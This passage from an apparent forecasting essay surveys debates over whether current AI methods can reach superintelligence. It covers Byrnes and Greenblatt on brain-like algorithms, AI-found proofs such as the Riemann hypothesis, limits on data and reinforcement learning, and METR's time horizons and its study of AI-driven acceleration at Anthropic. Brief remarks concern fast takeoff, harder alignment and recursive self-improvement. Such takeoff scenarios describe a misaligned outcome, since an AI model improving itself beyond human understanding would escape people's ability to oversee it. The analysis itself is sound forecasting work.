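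Fixed weights are the most precisely stated of all these gaps, but also the one that could most easily turn out not to matter. Suppose a company employs a model for six months in an unfamiliar job, and the model, by keeping notes and rereading them, improves as fast as a good human recruit. Sutton could say that it had not really learned, because its weights had not changed, but the practical gap would be gone. He would have a strong case if the model's progress levelled off as the notes piled up, or if it could use its notes but never formed a new concept from them.

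### Reasoning with rules and variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that hold for every possible case. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. A person would guess that the rule is "copy the input", but the network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and in training the last digit had always been 0.

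In a conventional program, the rule would be y = x, where x is a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables. He has defended this approach, called neurosymbolic AI, throughout the rise of language models.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, makes a related argument about invention. He told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, in which more data and parameters make the holes smaller but never remove them. He wants to add a graph of concepts that can change after training. His company says its system suggested a layered lattice, like a butterfly's wing, to an engineer who wanted a strong, flexible and light sheet. But when the article's author and her editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced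 something similar. Scientists had published on such lattices for decades, so neither answer needed a new concept.

Arithmetic can test Marcus's claim that AI needs symbols, but the result depends on what counts as the system. A system that has learned the rule for multiplication should be as accurate with fifty-digit numbers as with five-digit ones, given enough steps. A language model can write a short multiplication program, run it and get the right answer every time. Marcus could call the program the symbolic component he had asked for, while a believer in scaling could call it a tool that the network had learned to use. If both descriptions are acceptable, Marcus's claim doesn't predict whether current methods will stall. The stronger claim, that developers must build symbolic machinery into the model's design, does make a prediction. It would be wrong if networks that had only learned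 to use ordinary software became reliable at long chains of reasoning in new fields.

### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2025 that superintelligence will come from a kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered. He starts from the belief that language models will fall short, which he says he does not try to prove. He then works out what would follow if the missing ingredient were what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

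Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design, unmodified, invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes attributes most of these abilities to the cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, starting from random connections. A person who wants to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control practises for a few hours. Someone who wants a language model to run a restaurant might collect the emails of successful owners or build a simulated restaurant to train it in, but a human owner needs neither.

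Byrnes thinks language models differ in kind from brain-like systems because they get their abilities mainly by imitating human text. If a certain reply often follows a certain context in the pretraining data, the model becomes more likely to give that reply in that context. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of starting to repeat it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one. Byrnes argues that imitation gives a model human abilities quickly but offers no obvious way past existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, but the process that brought it to human level could also take it further.

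In his boldest claim, Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level system at human speed and even train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a thousandth would be 2.5 × 10²¹. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about ten months. But one rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take the same chip 95 years. Byrnes must therefore think that the essential part of what the brain does takes about a hundredth of that estimate. He bases this on his own reading of neuroscience, and no one has yet tested it by building such a system.

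A small group could then find the method suddenly. Researchers would develop it on toy problems, and it would attract little attention at first because language models would outperform it at everything. Most of the work would go into making it useful at all. After that, Byrnes expects it to reach superintelligence with zero to thirty person-years of research, because its developers could add neurons, speed it up, copy it, and search some 100,000 existing papers about the brain for further improvements. He expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less. He also thinks such a system would be much harder to align.

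Byrnes argues that simple ideas can take a long time to find, in reply to the common objection that a method this powerful would have been found already. For example, statisticians were confused about causation for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework. The example shows that a late discovery is possible, but not that there is one still to be made.

### Whether a new method would first appear in weak form

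Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay. His argument does not depend on language models reaching superintelligence. He says people will use an incomplete version of any new method before they have the complete one. They might combine it with language models, or make up for its inefficiency with a large data centre. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a far bigger cluster and a cruder version of the method to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The new method would then add to existing trends, perhaps accelerating them, instead of appearing suddenly.

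Greenblatt also denies that a simple core implies quick development. He says one could explain the core of modern language models in about thirty pages, yet they took years of research to reach their present level. He also reads the history of Go differently. He estimates from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. That increase is small by AI's standards but still leaves room for intermediate systems.

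Byrnes answered that the brain's components may do nothing impressive until nearly all of them are in place, so the weak version would exist but nobody would notice it. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, arguing that a student with a reflex to repeat whatever she heard would understand less. Greenblatt replied that language models already benefit more from imitation than this suggests, since training on miscellaneous code improves them in many other contexts.

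Evolution gives Greenblatt's view some support. Natural selection keeps changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably built up through many versions that each worked. But engineers need not copy its parts in that order, and they could have most of them while still missing a crucial one. Watching systems that learn without imitating people will show who was right. If one becomes commercially useful while still clearly worse than humans at most things, and then improves over several years, Greenblatt's account fits. If such systems stay confined to toy problems while researchers report that they understand more and more of the cortex, Byrnes's scenario remains possible.

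### Companies building the alternatives

Investors have begun to fund several of these ideas. The sums in the table come from Transformer, except for SSI's total, which Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August. The note on Oak Lab comes from Sutton's July interview in 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*.

| Company | Led by | Approach | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
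| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed | $7 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, chairman | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models, including interactive video | $1 billion in 2026 |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million in its latest round |
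| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | Continual learning from experience | Still raising money in July 2026 |

Together they have raised a little over $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent on computation in the third quarter of 2026. They may still be important, especially if Byrnes is right that a better method would need little computation. But Javed admits that a new approach will perform worse than language models before it performs better, and these companies will have to keep their investors through that period.

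Ineffable departs furthest from current practice. According to the company's investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wants a system that discovers everything through its own experience, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, with no pretraining. His difficulty will be finding a substitute for the clear wins and losses that AlphaZero learned from. The world-model companies depart less, since they still train large neural networks on large amounts of data. Cameron compares today's general-purpose world models with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. To improve them, developers need far more video of ordinary life, and some startups already pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

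The largest AI companies are also exploring approaches beyond current methods. Google DeepMind has a programme to build world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, estimates that there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. If his company finds them, it can immediately test them on some of the world's largest computers.

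## What results since 2025 show about the limits of current methods

Results since 2025 have tested several of sceptics' predictions about what current systems cannot do. There is plenty of evidence from mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, but little about learning on the job or acting in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Original reasoning

Lerchner suspects that models trained on human work may only recombine ideas people already have, and Sutton has said that generative AI cannot make real discoveries. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI. Tao predicted that humans and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. The hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, states that all zeros of a particular function, apart from a well-understood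 set, have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

Five weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Alpöge worked with one of the company's unreleased models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

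OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Its models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result means that no procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size.

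Test scores rose just as quickly. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier. High scores on published tests can mislead because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns, test questions often leak into training data. Open conjectures don't have this problem because there is no known answer to leak.

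### How the matrix-multiplication proof works

An actual argument makes it easier to judge whether models only recombine known work. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method still works when the entries are blocks of numbers, so a program can apply it to smaller and smaller blocks. The number of multiplications then grows as n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

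In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. Decades of work had brought the known upper limit down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible because the answer has n² entries.

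Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned their argument into an explicit algorithm. It relies on a trick for getting several products out of fewer multiplications. Suppose we want to multiply the same number a by four others, p₁, p₂, p₃ and q. We pack the four into two polynomials in z, using an extra symbol ε as a marker:

E₁ = p₁ + (εq − p₂)z

E₂ = p₂ − p₃z

We multiply both by a, multiply the second result by z, and add:

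aE₁ + z·aE₂ = ap₁ + εaq·z − ap₃z²

The two terms that contain ap₂ cancel, so aq can take the middle place. We can read three of the products from this line and the fourth, ap₂, from aE₂.

This saves nothing with single numbers, because multiplying a by a two-term polynomial already takes two multiplications. It helps when a and the others are long polynomials. Then c multiplications give c + 1 complete products and the middle part of one more, while each packed polynomial is only one term longer than the originals. The additional product is too long for its gap and spills into its neighbours, but every term that spills contains the marker ε. Dropping the terms with ε removes the overflow from the neighbours, and dividing the contents of the gap by ε gives the middle part of the additional product.

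So every c multiplications give two extra outputs, a gain of 2/c, but the polynomials also grow, typically by a proportion of 3/c. Pass applies the trick in 2d variables at once, so the gains multiply, and then to all three dimensions of a matrix product. For large d, each round multiplies the side of the matrix the method can handle by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d), and the number of multiplications by about (1 + 3/c)^(6d). The exponent is the logarithm of the second factor divided by the logarithm of the first. As c grows, this approaches (6 × 3)/(4 × 2), which is 9/4. In Pass's exact formula, c = 10 already gives about 2.367, just below the old record.

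On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A companion result sets a minimum size for such networks, and enough rounds of compression would bring the network below it.

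The proof of the upper bound uses old ingredients, such as the marker ε, which dates from around 1980. It still refutes the claim that models only recombine, if "recombining" means producing variations on arguments already in the literature. The word could also include assembling old parts in a way that specialists had missed for decades, but a great deal of human mathematics does the same, so being limited to that would not rule out superintelligence. The models could not have copied the final answer either, since most experts expected a different one.

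### Whether the models form new concepts

A weaker version of Lerchner's worry, that models combine existing concepts brilliantly but do not form new ones, is still plausible. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros whose real part is above 7/8. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

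Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used an AI system to read 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release and look for new proof devices. The search found no precedent for several devices, including the central one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation. More often, the proofs applied an established method in a new setting. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of those that reorganised parts of twentieth-century mathematics. These findings are provisional because the search for precedents was incomplete and the sample favours famous problems.

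Zador's map of the Riemann proof shows a similar pattern. The proof has steps in 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between steps join two different fields. Both figures are higher than for the other four proofs on the map, three of which humans found. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, mostly by file names, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A system that has read the literature of every field can try connections that no single person would know to try.

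This breadth could be a substitute for insight or a form of it. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a stricter test, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". The packing trick arguably passes. It is short, other mathematicians have already generalised it, and filling the empty middle place seems natural in hindsight. Nobody can yet apply the test to the Riemann proof, because people do not understand it. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

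In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a reasonable demand of mathematics as a human activity, but it has little bearing on whether AI can exceed human ability. If anything, a system that could solve problems in ways nobody could follow would be more worrying. Some AI proofs have also been useful to people. For example, Xie used a lemma from one of OpenAI's papers to extend that paper's result to a wider class of circuits.

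The AI proofs also differ from human ones in ways that suggest AI systems are not simply imitating human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs are more likely to differ from human ones when the proposition is more complex. AI proofs tended to rebuild results from foundations instead of citing established shortcuts.

### How much the human did

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have done it alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Alpöge's announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, partly supports him. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that both appear in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work to the right counterpart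 in the full problem. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

So the choice of direction was at least partly human, which matters because Sutskever and others think models lack judgement about what to try. The objection fits OpenAI's October release less well, because it contained 722 manuscripts, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a single batch, and people can hardly have steered each of them for months. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if models were better than humans at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce far more results than had appeared. OpenAI released its manuscripts eight weeks later. The release doesn't prove that models are better at every part of mathematics, but it removes the evidence he had for thinking they were not.

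### Reliability and perception

A model can fail a hundred times on a lemma and still succeed, because a proof checker rejects the failed attempts. Such mistakes would matter more for an agent that sends emails or operates machinery, because it often gets only one attempt. OpenAI warned that its results without Lean proofs, which a checker can verify, might contain errors, and in October it withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after someone found a sign error, as Maier notes.

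Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86%.

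A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% when the test was repeated, so the drop shows that many of the failures are intermittent. A model that fails at random on 3% of attempts would get five in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), though the altered wording makes the comparison with the exam rough. Random failures are easier to manage than consistent ones because a second model, or a second attempt, will catch many of them.

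Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text. This fits LeCun's view that the methods behind progress in language transfer poorly to the physical world. But answering questions about pictures differs from predicting what an action will do, the ability he thinks language models lack. The exam also doesn't show whether more visual training data would close the gap. Someone who expects scaling to work can point out that 96% is already a high score on questions chosen to be difficult for machines.

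### Running out of text

The most precisely predicted limit was the supply of human text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that if trends continued, developers would be training models on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The scaling rule from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a date within that range. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so 300 trillion is about 214 times as many. If model size grows in proportion, training takes 214² times the computation, or about 46,000 times. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the increase takes a little under eight years from Chinchilla's release in 2022, which gives a date around 2030. Developers often train on more text per parameter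 than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this makes the date earlier.

Two remedies have worked better than pessimists expected. One is to train on good text that a model has rewritten. The Chinese company Moonshot tested this in its *Kimi K2* report (2025). A model trained ten times on the same passages correctly answered about 24% of questions in a test of factual recall, compared with about 29% for a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions. Rewriting helps a model learn more from existing text, but it adds no new facts.

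The other remedy is to have the model generate its own experience. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. This shows that models can improve on checkable problems without more human writing. It provides little evidence about whether a system could do without pretraining, as Silver hopes, because the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

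### What more reinforcement learning buys

If reinforcement learning replaces pretraining on text as the main source of progress, further progress will be limited by how much reinforcement learning can improve models. It extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether its answer was right.

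In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) used charts that OpenAI had published with o1 to estimate how much computation reinforcement learning needs to improve a model. An improvement that took 100 times more computation for thinking took about 10,000 times more, or 100 squared, for reinforcement learning. By earlier estimates, 100 times more computation for pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, was equivalent to 1,000 times more for thinking. Ord therefore squared the 1,000 and concluded that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to deliver the same step.

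Developers could afford the first few large increases in reinforcement learning compute because they had been spending so little on it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning takes six years, while a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes two.

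Ord's estimate depends on a few charts from one company. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured the relationship directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with computation C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, training with ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain, and more computation can add only the remaining 9%. Returns are good in the middle of the curve but poor near the ceiling, so there is no fixed exchange rate like Ord's. However, the ceiling differed between training recipes, so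 better algorithms can raise it. The curve also describes only one model on one kind of problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training had made the models more reliable at reasoning they could already do. Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that the training had been too short. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

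Later events favour Liu's side but can't settle the matter. It is hard to believe that a model with only pretraining would have found the proofs of 2026, even given enough attempts. FrontierMath scores rose from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months, and in November 2026 METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete was still growing rapidly. These trends show that returns to scaling have not collapsed, but outsiders cannot tell how large they are, because companies were raising their spending, improving their algorithms and giving models more time to think all at once.

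### Learning after training

Progress on continual learning is slower, or at least less visible. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a direct remedy for the fixed weights that Sutton criticises. A model read a passage and wrote study notes, such as implications of the text, and the researchers updated its weights on those notes. They then asked it questions without showing it the passage. Training on the passage alone hardly helped, and the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Training on its own notes raised this to 47%, after reinforcement learning had taught it which notes worked. But when the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

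So a language model can learn from its own notes by changing its weights, but this experiment did not solve catastrophic forgetting. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025), a paper from Google, proposes updating different parts of a network at different speeds, so that the fast parts learn new information while the slow parts retain old knowledge. The idea resembles Sutton's separate step sizes, but Google's researchers tested it on small language models. It suggests that forgetting might be fixed by improving current systems.

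Developers have got surprisingly far without models that learn by updating their weights as they work. Alpöge and Claude worked together for months, and a Lean library is a kind of memory outside the model. Once Lean's checker has accepted a lemma, the model can cite it and build on it without remembering the proof or checking it again. This is learning in the sense that the stock of usable knowledge grows, even though the weights don't change. But it works because every entry in the library is correct. A model that kept notes about running a restaurant would have no checker to catch mistaken conclusions, so errors could pile up along with the lessons.

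### What the record supports

The large advances have come on tasks where success can be clearly tested. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said he expected the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Judging which research is worth doing may be an exception, since *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows that models still assess safety-research proposals less well than experts.

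Results since 2025 strongly support the current paradigm if it is defined broadly enough to include incremental changes to large trained networks. The systems are still large neural networks built on pretraining, and they have done things that well-informed people expected to take decades. The results give much weaker support to the narrower claim that language models built the same way only have to get bigger. Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and automatic checkers all contributed, and no public experiment shows how far size alone would have gone.

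Sceptics who predicted that language models would stall at imitation were wrong. Those who predicted that the models would need feedback from something other than human text have a better case, and can fairly add that such feedback is scarce outside mathematics, software and games. A model proving another famous theorem would therefore do little to settle the argument, whereas the results in the table would do more.

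| Disputed ability | Would count for current methods | Would count for the need for new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Forming concepts | A model introduces a concept that specialists in several fields adopt | AI keeps solving open problems, but only with concepts that people already had |
| Work without a quick test | Training on mathematics and code also improves long projects in business or experimental science | Gains stay confined to tasks that a program can score |
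| Perception | More visual data and computation bring consistent accuracy up to the human level | The gap persists, and a system built around a world model closes it with far less data |
| Progress without new human text | Models keep improving broadly after developers have used up the public stock | Broad improvement stops while scores on checkable tasks still rise |
| Returns to reinforcement learning | New tasks and better recipes keep raising the ceiling | Ceilings stay where they are through several further tenfold increases in computation |
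| Learning on the job | A model with notes or small weight updates keeps pace with a good recruit for a year | Its progress levels off within weeks, while a system of a different design continues to improve |

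## How arrival dates are forecast, and what they imply about the method

The results so far favour current methods, broadly defined, but don't show when those methods might produce superintelligence. To estimate a date, forecasters usually choose a measure of what AI can do, project its growth, and estimate the level at which AI could automate AI research. They then add the time those automated researchers would need to develop superintelligence. Each step involves judgement, so two forecasters who agree about today's models can still reach dates that are decades apart.

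### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR has assumed that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer, which we can write as

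p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed four times in five on tasks of just under 7 hours, and once in five on tasks of 108 hours. The 27 hours are the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

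*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest figures, published on 20 November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The doubling time has fallen to about 110 days in the latest figures. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computation. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

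Forecast dates are sensitive to the growth rate. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so going from 27-hour tasks to year-long ones takes 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach them in the middle of 2030.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is also more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that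 across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth may have reflected this easier range.

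Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that by early 2026 models could complete nearly all the tasks in even its expanded set. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On METR's November figures for public models, her January guess looks about right, though METR has changed its tasks since then.

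### Tests and real work

A longer time horizon on software tasks brings the automation of AI research closer only if the gains carry over to the rest of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

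In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as horizons on tests do, they would reach any given length only about 18 months after horizons on tests. But Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay would grow every month, and the growth rate on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to how soon research will be automated.

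### METR's study of Anthropic

METR has also tried to find out directly how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

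The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

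The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR saw two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

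METR also guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. This is the most important claim for forecasting, because a speedup caused by AI should grow as AI improves. It is also the hardest to check, and outsiders have to take it largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) and its analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

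The speedup may have a cause other than AI systems doing research. After METR's study, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of notes, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that jump to AI systems doing research. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so it may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of it now.

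Further measurements should help distinguish the two explanations. If a better training method gave Anthropic a single jump, its progress should continue at about the new rate or slow down, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If overall progress becomes twice as fast, that implies the people doing the research have sped up by much more. Cotra works this out in stages, starting with the two sources of effective compute, which are training computation and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half the growth, measured in doublings. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

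Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation)

With the same computation for experiments, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Because she is unsure how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she assumes that progress is two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about ten times, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about twelve times as fast.

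Tadepalli (2026) raises an economist-style objection to this calculation in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computation for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, doubling that computation would halve the labour needed for a tripling, from nine times to 4.5 times. AI would still have helped, but it would explain less of the acceleration.

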